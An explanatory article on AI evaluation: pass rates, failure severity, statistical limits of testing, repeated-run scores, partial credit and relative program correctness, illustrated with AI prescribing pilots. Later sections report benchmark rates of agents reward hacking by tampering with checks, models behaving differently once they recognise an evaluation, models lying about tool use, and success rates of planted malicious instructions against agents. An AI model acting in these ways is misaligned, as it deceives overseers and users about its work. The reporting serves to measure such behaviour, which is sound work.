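# Measuring how close an AI system's behaviour comes to correct, and what that shows about safety

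## Correct behaviour, pass rates and safety claims

Developers usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it handles correctly. A coding assistant that solves 870 of 1,000 programming problems scores 87%. Customers and regulators use such scores to compare systems, and sometimes as evidence that a system is safe enough to use. This method treats an output with one wrong digit the same as one that is wrong throughout, and a harmless error the same as a fatal one. Researchers have therefore built finer measures, which score how much of an output is right or how far it is from a right one. Whether these measures can support a safety claim depends first on what "correct", "failure" and "safe" mean. Engineers developed most of this vocabulary for conventional software.

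### Correct relative to a specification

Behaviour is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do. For a calculator, the specification is ordinary arithmetic. For an assistant that answers medical questions, it may run to many pages of guidelines and still not cover every case. Even a mathematical proof that a program is correct establishes only that the code agrees with some formal specification, as Shaw and Kang (2024) point out in *tl;dr*. If the specification is wrong, a program that has been proved correct can still do the wrong thing.

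Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case of this kind that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adjusting a valve that let in catalyst, which set how strongly the reaction ran. The engineers had written a rule that if something went wrong, the computer must keep all "controlled variables" unchanged. They meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. When something went wrong moments after the valve had opened to add more catalyst, the computer left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

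Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, use a compact notation for what went wrong there, which they take from the software engineer Michael Jackson:

E, S ⊢ R

Here E stands for the known facts about the environment, S for the specification of the machine, and R for what people actually require. The symbol ⊢ means "is enough to prove". The reactor's program satisfied S as the programmers read it, but S together with the chemistry in E did not lead to R. Shaw calls the match between a system and the real need "fitness for purpose" and distinguishes it from conformance to a specification.

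*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. This standard definition covers both kinds of mismatch, since a system can fail by violating its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Tests detect only violations of the specification the testers used, so the reactor program could have passed every test its programmers wrote.

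### Who judges, and how the pass rate comes about

A judge has to compare each output with the specification. The judge may be a program that checks outputs against stored answers, a human expert, or another AI model. The choice hardly matters for arithmetic but matters a lot in medicine, as a pilot in the US state of Utah shows. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has processed renewals of existing prescriptions there. The judge in the first phase is a licensed physician, who reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's response to the state's medical board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months the reviewers agreed with 91% of the system's renewals and 69% of its escalations, the cases it passed on to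 a human.

The other 9% of renewals may not all be errors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports from early data that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between physicians, and another panel of reviewers might have produced a different percentage.

Many tasks also have no single right output. For this reason, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, prefer the words "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Nobody can define the correct picture for an image generator to draw, but a designer can still find some pictures unacceptable. "Correct" is best read just as broadly, to mean any output that the judge accepts under the specification.

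Once the judge has ruled on every test case, the arithmetic is simple. If the system handles k of n cases correctly,

pass rate = k / n.

Lavazza and Morasca give the same formula under the name "accuracy", which is the share of test cases where the system meets its requirements. A developer can call the system correct if its accuracy exceeds some minimum. One way to set the minimum is to measure human performance. For example, a developer could measure how often a group of doctors diagnoses correctly and require the system to do no worse than their average.

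Pass rates of this sort already serve as evidence for systems that affect patients. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that Doctronic told state regulators its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. The AI's plan differed in the other four cases, and the percentage would be the same whether those differences were all matters of preference or all potentially fatal.

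A pass rate also describes a sample. Users want to know something closer to accuracy as Larwood and colleagues define it, which is the probability of an acceptable response to an input drawn from a given distribution. The fraction k / n only estimates that probability, and how good the estimate is depends on the number of test cases and how the developer chose them. Lavazza and Morasca note that nobody can usually compute the true figure over all the inputs that might occur, because there are too many. The outputs of generative models are also partly random, so the same case can pass on one run and fail on the next, and a developer has to decide whether one success is enough.

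### Why learned systems are expected to be wrong sometimes

When a conventional program fails, the programmers knew in principle what it should do but specified or built it wrongly. Machine learning is for problems where nobody can fully specify the correct behaviour. No physician can fully state which patterns of pixels in a scan mean a malignant tumour, so developers collect scans with known diagnoses and fit a model to them. These are a small part of all the scans that hospitals will ever produce, so the model has to generalise from them. Lavazza and Morasca observe that it is easy to build a system that is right on every example in the collection, but that such a system may fail often on new inputs and would be of little use. Developers therefore aim for a model that is right on most inputs, old and new, and choose the candidate with the fewest failures. Some failures almost always remain,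 and Lavazza and Morasca regard them as intrinsic to such systems.

ISO/IEC 25059, the international standard for the quality of AI systems, contains the same admission. Its joint publishers, ISO and IEC (2023), reused their general software definition of "functional correctness" as the degree to which a system gives correct results "with the needed degree of precision". They added a note that AI systems, especially those built on machine learning, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A later clause explains that people expect a certain error rate in the outputs, so it is necessary to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully. A draft second edition was out for a vote until March 2026. The European standards body CEN circulated it as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), and it keeps the note word for word.

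The mention of incorrectness is useful because, if some errors are certain, an inspector learns little from asking whether the system ever errs, and has to ask how often and how badly it errs. Writing about software engineering, Shaw similarly argues that most software needs only "sufficient correctness", meaning results good enough for the job, and that buyers should demand more confidence when the consequences of failure are worse. They should also demand more when the software is more automated, because a human observer is then less likely to notice a problem and step in.

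### Severity, conditions of use and the safety claim

Severity is how much harm a failure does if it happens. Avižienis and colleagues describe the usual engineering practice of grouping possible failures into severity levels and setting a maximum acceptable probability for each level. The number of levels and the limits depend on the application. Minor failures, at the mild end of the scale, do about as much harm as correct service does good. Catastrophic failures, at the other end, do harm that is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or too great to compare with it.

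Utah's regulators track how serious the disagreements between the Doctronic system and physicians are, separately from how often the two agree. When they disagree, the company grades the case on a published scale of medical risk. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the graded cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Because physicians still authorised every request, these results reflect the system and its supervisors together and are only weak evidence of how the system would behave alone.

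How often each failure happens depends on the situations in which a system is used and how often each one occurs. Engineers call this the operational profile. Suppose an assistant writes 99% of orders for adults correctly and 80% of orders for children. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it scores 89.5%. The same assistant will get about 98% right in a clinic where one patient in twenty is a child, and 80% in a children's hospital. Avižienis and colleagues therefore treat the use environment as part of the specification, and count an omission in the description of that environment as a fault in the specification.

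Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can have one without the other. A railway signal stuck on red is unreliable, but it causes no collisions, although it delays every train. The reactor program was the opposite case, since it did just what its programmers had specified and the reactor overheated. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 lists reliability and safety as separate characteristics of a product, with "faultlessness" under reliability and "fail safe" under safety.

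Pass rates and safety can also conflict. An assistant that sends every doubtful order to a pharmacist completes less of its work but probably hurts fewer people. The Utah slides described the Doctronic system as generally too cautious and presented this as a strength. The same caution would lower a pass rate that counts every needless referral as an error.

A safety claim puts severity, probability and conditions of use into one sentence: harm of a given severity stays below a given probability under stated conditions of use. In symbols,

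P(harm of severity s or worse | conditions of use C) < p.

One example would be that, in outpatient care for adults, fewer than one order in a million leads to a death. The claim has to be about probability because, as Shaw argues, generative AI has a statistical basis, so any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. To show that such a claim holds, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A pass rate can be used in that argument, but it doesn't measure how severe the failures are, and it describes performance under test conditions, which may differ from the conditions of use.

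### Two ways to measure closeness

A closeness measure is any score of how close a behaviour is to correct. It needs a reference, which is the answer, distribution or rule that the tester compares the behaviour with. There are two kinds of closeness measure.

A ratio measure is the share of cases, parts or steps that are right. If an assistant copies out a recipe of ten steps and gets nine of them right, its copy scores 0.9. The pass rate is the simplest ratio measure, which counts whole test cases.

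A distance measure, which some authors call a proximity measure, shows how far an output is from a correct one, or from breaking a rule. If a program forecasts a high of 21 degrees and the day reaches 23, the forecast is off by 2 degrees. Where the rule forbids something dangerous, a distance measure can also identify near failures, which did no harm but scored close to a harmful failure. For example, if a driverless car stops ten centimetres short of a pedestrian, nobody is injured, but its developer would still want to know about it.

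### An invented example: two medication assistants

AI systems have begun to write prescriptions as well as renew them. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Utah had approved a Nolla Health system that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The following case is invented and much simpler than any real pilot.

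Two assistants each write 1,000 medication orders. The specification gives one correct dose for each order and allows no tolerance, so a judge passes an order only if the dose is exactly right.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exactly right | 990 | 950 |
| Wrong | 10, each a tenfold overdose | 50, each a dose one percent too high |
| Pass rate | 99% | 95% |

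A hospital that saw only the bottom row would buy Assistant A. Which assistant is safer?

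## What a pass rate can and cannot show

Assistant B is probably safer, despite its lower pass rate. For most drugs a dose one percent too high makes no difference, while a tenfold overdose can kill, and only Assistant A wrote any tenfold overdoses. But B's 1,000 orders don't prove that it never writes one. If it writes one in every 5,000 orders, a test of 1,000 orders would miss the problem about four times in five, and a longer test would be more likely to catch it.

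### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p, and the probability that all n tests pass is

(1 − p)^n.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, apply this expression to language models that answer the same prompt many times. To turn it into a limit on p, a tester asks how high the failure rate could be before a clean run became a real surprise. By convention, a surprise is something that would happen one time in twenty:

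(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The result is the 95% upper limit, meaning that if the true failure rate were higher, n tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

The upper limit on Assistant B's rate of tenfold overdoses is 0.3%, so a hospital that writes 1,000 orders a day can't rule out three such overdoses a day. Assistant A made ten in 1,000 orders, and the same reasoning gives a lower limit of about 0.5% for its true rate. The test was long enough to rank the two assistants on this error, but not to show that B is safe.

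The number of tests grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test a second | Failures at this rate with ten million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years | 1 every 100 days |

A developer who runs 30,000 tests without a failure has done far more than most benchmarks require, but still can't exclude 1,000 failures a day in a service with ten million daily uses. A thousand clumsy sentences a day would matter little, but a thousand overdoses would be a disaster. To support the claim that fewer than one medication order in a million leads to a death, a developer would need about three million consecutive orders without one. If one patient died during the test, the upper limit on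 the death rate would rise to about 4.7/n for n orders, so the developer would need about 4.7 million orders.

Civil aviation aims for flight-critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could confirm by testing that software meets this target, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They added, as a rule of thumb, that if all you know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless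 car must cover to show that it is safe, and it is why some researchers try to forecast rare failures from small test sets.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run many copies at once. With ten thousand copies, the 95 years in the table shrink to less than four days. But a person or program still has to judge three billion answers, and either can make mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their automated judge against a human on 200 responses, and it caught 76% of those the human marked as failures. If a judge misses a quarter of failures at random, a clean record only supports a limit of about 4/n.

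### Many prompts or many runs

A thousand tests can mean a thousand different prompts, or a hundred prompts run ten times each. The choice matters because a language model's output is partly random. Broadwater and Broadwater gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of safety tests, to the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B. They found that 7.50% of responses were unsafe with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so five runs were enough to estimate the average.

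Five runs were much worse at showing which prompts were dangerous. The number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 in five runs to 1,554 in the longer test. Of the 4,923 prompts with five clean runs, 790 failed at least once there. The formula predicts this, since five clean runs on a single prompt only rule out failure rates above 45%. Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a classifier to predict from a prompt's wording and meaning which clean prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures. That makes extra testing more efficient, but most of the hidden failures were in other prompts.

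Repeated runs also allow scores that are stricter or more lenient than the plain pass rate. Suppose each independent run on a task succeeds with probability q. Then:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − q)^k.
- pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, q^k.
- A threshold score is the probability that at least m of the k runs succeed, which is the sum of C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k − j) for j from m to k. Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k.

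The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. The threshold score equals pass@k when m is 1 and pass^k when m is k.

Two hypothetical agents both pass 90% of the time. The patchy agent always fails the same tenth of tasks and always passes the rest. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any given run of any task.

| | Patchy agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
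| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| At least 4 of 5 runs right | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

If people use both agents on the same mix of tasks as in the test, each will fail about 100 times in 1,000 uses, so the last row does not show that the erratic agent is more dangerous. The agents differ in what people can do about their failures.

The patchy agent fails the same tenth of tasks every time, so retrying doesn't help. An operator who knows which tasks those are can forbid them and rely on the agent for everything else. An operator who doesn't know may use the agent where those tasks make up half of the work, and it will fail 50% of the time there. If the test happened to leave those tasks out, the agent would have scored 100%.

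The erratic agent's failures aren't confined to particular tasks, so forbidding some tasks won't make it safer. A month of good results on a task doesn't guarantee success tomorrow. But its failure rate is 10% on every task, and comparing runs can catch errors. If three independent runs vote, the majority is right 97% of the time. This only helps if the vote comes before the agent acts, because the agent can't retry after deleting files or sending a prescription.

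Real models fall between the two patterns. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small model four times on each of 7,254 reasoning problems. It was right in 85.6% of attempts, with a pass@4 of 97.0% and a pass^4 of 64.1%. A purely patchy model with that pass rate would have scored 85.6% on both measures, and a purely erratic one would have scored nearly 100% on pass@4 and 54% on pass^4. Further training raised the pass rate by 11 points and pass^4 by 28 points, mostly because the model became consistent on problems it had solved only some of the time.

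Two models can also be consistently right about equally often but fail in different ways. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark about changes in land use over four decades of satellite images, reports three runs of each model on 226 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol was right all three times on 184 questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 183. But GPT-6.1 Sol got 31 questions wrong every time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 15 wrong every time and had more questions with mixed results. Asking the same model again would therefore help users of Claude Sonnet 5.5 more often.

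A single run may not show how much two systems differ in reliability. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on one set of 25 engineering problems were too close to separate statistically. Over repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time, while there were only 16 that GPT-6 Sol solved every time.

### Humanity's First Exam

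*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures how consistently models get easy things right. Most benchmarks get harder as models improve, so they measure the most difficult thing a model can do. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

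The team first wrote "seed" questions, each aimed at a single skill. A seed had to be easy for people to understand and solve, and a failure had to look absurd in a model that can do advanced mathematics. At least one of five leading models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The final questions come in families of four, each family built from one seed, so the test covers close variants of a question as well as repeated tries at the same one. A Princeton study of agent reliability also scores consistency separately from accuracy, but few benchmarks had combined repetition and variation.

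Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The drop was far larger for weaker models. One could solve nearly every family with several tries but was consistent on only 18.6%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. This is closer to the patchy pattern. These failures are a smaller risk for a company that uses a model to read contracts than for one that uses it to read photographs of gauges.

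The scores don't measure how often the same models fail in ordinary use. The team kept only seeds that had already made a model fail, so the questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. The test is also small for a safety claim, since a model that answered all 544 questions correctly could still have a failure rate of 0.5% on questions like these. Miscounting coffee mugs is also harmless in itself. The result is best read as evidence against the common assumption that a model that can solve very hard problems must be dependable on easy ones.

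### Cheating rates and what they leave out

Pass rates for dangerous or dishonest behaviour have the same limits, as recently published figures show. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks for AI agents. One measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the check. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated at a rate of 4.1%. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

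A company choosing an agent should take differences that large into account, but the small rates are harder to interpret. If Gray Swan ran all 25 scenarios equally often, a model could reach about 4% by cheating in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, in which case the customers in that scenario would always get a dishonest agent.

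The rate also depends on who chose the scenarios. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on that test, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. It was still the most honest model on CheatBench, and the next best, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Each rate describes only the scenarios in its own test, so neither 4.1% nor 11% is the model's "true" rate of cheating.

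The pass rate does not measure how often an agent meets such temptations at work. Gray Swan warns that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so even a small rate of cheating adds up to frequent dishonest actions, and it recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero. If an agent had twenty such chances a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat at least once on about 15% of days. A company with a thousand such agents would see about 160 cases a day. Some might be trivial shortcuts and others might hide a broken safety check, but the rate gives them all equal weight.

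### From test cases to conditions of use

The failure rate in service is an average over the conditions of use:

failure rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … ,

where w₁ is the share of uses that fall into the first kind of situation and f₁ is the failure rate there. A benchmark has its own shares, which reflect what its makers found interesting or easy to write, so its average can differ from the one in service.

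Sometimes a test leaves out most of the situations a claim is supposed to cover. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, give the example of a developer who advertises the fewest hallucinations in "clinical patient care" after testing mainly on electronic medical records. They propose that, before running any tests, evaluators write down who will use the system, how, and what is out of scope. Evaluators then break each broad requirement into criteria a judge can check against a single response. For a chatbot in a measles outbreak, "do not increase transmission risk" becomes, among other things, a rule that the chatbot must ask about vaccination status instead of assuming it. The evaluators can then report what share of the criteria they tested, so readers can see how narrow the test was.

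Even with the right mix of situations, a model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings when working as coding agents, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching.

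The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 57% to 84% of test runs, the reasoning mentioned that the model was being evaluated, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the comparison covered only six models. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, but a poor guide to how often any one of them would ignore a warning in real use.

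### Sampling from real use

The most direct remedy is to take the test cases from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for new versions of ChatGPT. The team picks recent conversations at random from users who allow it and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. Another AI model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur in real use. After release, the team runs the same checks on real traffic to see whether the forecasts were right.

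In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and on 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They focused on kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next. In 13 cases, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the older tests did so in 7. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

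The method did less well against a very simple alternative, which was to assume that every kind of misbehaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in the previous version. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not better overall, because many of the rates had hardly changed. The team also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for something, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, which they think they can fix.

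Random sampling from real use solves two of the problems above. It reproduces the mix of situations without anyone having to list them, at least for the period the sample comes from. It also makes the test hard to recognise. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 99% for traditional tests.

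But conditions of use can change after the sample is taken. People may give a new model tasks that they never gave the old one, especially if it comes with new tools. Attackers are a harder problem, since they look for inputs on which a system fails and keep trying until one works. A random sample of ordinary conversations would not show how often they succeed. Gray Swan therefore reports how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts to plant malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, which is pass@15 with a successful attack counted as a pass. iAfrica gives the rates as 2.3% for the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% for the worst, an open model from Nvidia.

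A random sample also consists mostly of common situations. If one order in twenty is for a child, a random sample of 1,000 medication orders contains about 50 for children. Even if the assistant gets all 50 right, its failure rate for children could be as high as 6%. Testers can include more orders for children and correct for it afterwards, but only if they already know that children are a group to worry about.

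Rare failures remain the main gap. OpenAI states that its simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages, which could mean up to 50 cases a day in a service with ten million daily messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues calculated that they could count on noticing a new kind in a sample of about 700,000 only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

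OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to make the system fail. These tests can find failures that random sampling would take years to reach. But testers choose the inputs most likely to cause failures, so their success rate does not measure how often ordinary users will encounter the same failures.

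## Scoring the share of a task or program that is right

Testers give partial credit by dividing an output into parts and scoring the share that is right, so a report with one slip scores higher than a blank page. For computer code, the parts are usually unit tests, short checks that each run the code on one input and compare the result with the correct output. For an essay or a medical answer, they are points on a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. In a long calculation, testers may count each intermediate result as right if it falls within a set tolerance. In a long task, they may count the steps an agent completes before it gets stuck.

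### The share of tests passed

In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) tested 24 language models on a kind of programming task that is easy to get nearly right. The models had to write post-conditions, which are small functions that check another program's output. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the post-condition has to check that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. The benchmark has 40 tasks, and each model tried each task ten times.

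Each test consists of an input and a possible output, which may be right or wrong. A model's post-condition passes the test if it gives the same verdict as the benchmark's own. The strict score, accept@1, is the share of the ten answers that pass every test. The partial score, Mean Passing Tests, is the average share of tests passed:

Mean Passing Tests = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10,

where s₁ is the share of tests that the first answer passes, and so on. If five answers pass every test and the other five pass 90% of them, accept@1 is 0.50 and Mean Passing Tests is 0.95.

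The commercial models scored considerably higher on Mean Passing Tests than on accept@1, so many of their wrong answers were nearly right. In one task, a program had to find the string with the longest "stutter", a letter repeated at least twice in a row. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, both from early 2025 or before, wrote post-conditions that passed 93% of the tests. The post-conditions failed three tests because they also counted repeated digits, such as "11". Prasetya and colleagues wanted to give credit for such answers because a developer can easily repair them. If nobody repaired this mistake, it would hardly matter in a collection of novels but would cause frequent errors in a list of phone numbers.

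Two answers can also fail the same share of tests in different ways. Prasetya and colleagues describe two faulty post-conditions for the largest-number program. One rejects −2 as the largest of −5, −2 and −10, because it wrongly requires a positive result. The other accepts 20 as the largest of 5, 2 and 10, because it never checks that the result is in the list. The first causes false alarms, which annoy developers until someone fixes the post-condition, while the second accepts broken programs, and nobody may notice. A post-condition that accepts everything would pass every test with a right output, so it would score 67% if two thirds of the tests were of that kind.

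The score also depends on who wrote the tests. The handwritten tests in this benchmark exercised every branch of the programs, but of the Claude 3.7 answers that passed them all, 32 (9.6%) failed when the researchers added automatically generated tests. Repetitive tests also distort scores. *Semantic Coverage*, by Al Blwi, Ayad and colleagues, discusses a related score, the share of deliberately planted faults that a set of tests detects. A set that detects ten copies of one fault scores higher than a set that detects nine different faults.

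### Right parts, wrong total

Even if every part is right, the whole can be wrong. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, had three language models check the security of small medical prediction models, such as one that diagnoses breast cancer. The agent had to measure four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and combine them into a weighted total out of 100. Eniolade scored its report as follows:

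score = 0.6 × (1 if the total is within 5 points of the reference, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (share of the four components within 0.10 of the reference).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 1.0 on all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o did so on 11 of 18. In one of GPT-4o's other runs, all four components were within tolerance, but the total was 34.84 instead of 56.84. Eniolade thinks the model probably made a mistake applying the weights by hand. The run scored 0.4, though it would have scored 0.8 if the score were simply the share of results that were right.

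How much this error matters depends on what the hospital does with the report. The scheme advises against using any model that scores below 65, so the wrong total led to the same advice as the right one. An error of the same size in the other direction would have given a total of 78.84, and the report would have rated the model conditionally acceptable.

The formula can also rank reports strangely. An agent that got all four components wrong would score 0.6 and beat the GPT-4o run if its errors cancelled out in the total. In five other runs, GPT-4o never wrote a report and scored zero, although Eniolade infers from the logs that it had worked out individual components correctly in four of them.

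A scoring tolerance can also be too loose. One of the breast cancer models had almost no resistance to small malicious changes in its input, with a reference value of 0.004. This near-zero value was the most important finding in the audit. But because the tolerance was 0.10, an agent could have reported 0.104, about 26 times the reference value, and still received full credit for that component. Eniolade points out this flaw and notes that no agent submitted such a value.

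### How partial credit dilutes errors

Suppose that each medication order from the two invented assistants has five fields: patient, drug, dose, route and frequency. An order with a tenfold overdose still has four of the five right and scores 0.8. Assistant A wrote ten such orders and 990 perfect ones, so its average is

(990 × 1 + 10 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.998.

More generally, if a fraction f of orders have one wrong field out of m, the average score is 1 − f/m. Testers can therefore raise the score by adding fields that the assistant always gets right, such as the date and the name of the hospital.

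| | Assistant A (10 tenfold overdoses) | Assistant B (50 doses one percent too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| Average share right, 5 fields | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Average share right, 20 fields | 0.9995 | 0.9975 |

Partial credit raises both assistants' scores but still ranks the more dangerous one first. If each order has 20 fields, ten potentially fatal orders lower Assistant A's score by only 0.05 percentage points. A model trained on such a score may also learn to earn the easy points.

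Testers could score an order zero whenever its dose is wrong. That would stop the dilution but bring back the original pass rates. A share counts each dose as either right or wrong, so it can't distinguish the two assistants by the size of their errors.

### When one program is more correct than another

All of these scores depend on which cases the testers count. Ali Mili, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and his colleagues have developed a comparison called relative correctness that doesn't. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) defines a program's "competence domain" as the set of inputs on which it meets its specification. One program is more correct than another if its competence domain contains all of the other's, and strictly more correct if it also contains at least one more input.

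Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a theory of program repair*, illustrate it with a small task. Given a whole number x, a program must produce two numbers whose product lies between x² and 2x². Three of their candidate programs do as follows:

| Program | Its two numbers | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2x and 1 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
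| Q | 2x and 2 | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| T | 2x and x | right | right | right | right | right | right |

T is strictly more correct than both P and Q. Neither P nor Q is more correct than the other, because only P is right on 1 and only Q is right on 3 and 4. If a tester tries each number from 0 to 4 once, Q passes 80% of the tests and P passes 60%. But a customer who only enters 1 will always get a right answer from P and never from Q.

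If θ(x) is the probability that a user enters x, a program's reliability is the sum of θ(x) over all the inputs in its competence domain. One program is at least as correct as another, in this sense, exactly when it is at least as reliable for every possible θ.

Khaireddine and colleagues prove one half of this. If the competence domain of T contains that of P, the sum for T includes every term in the sum for P. No term is negative, so T's reliability is at least as high as P's under every θ. For the other half, suppose that P is right on some input where T is wrong. Under the θ where users enter only that input, P has a reliability of 1 and T has a reliability of 0, so T is not at least as reliable as P under every θ.

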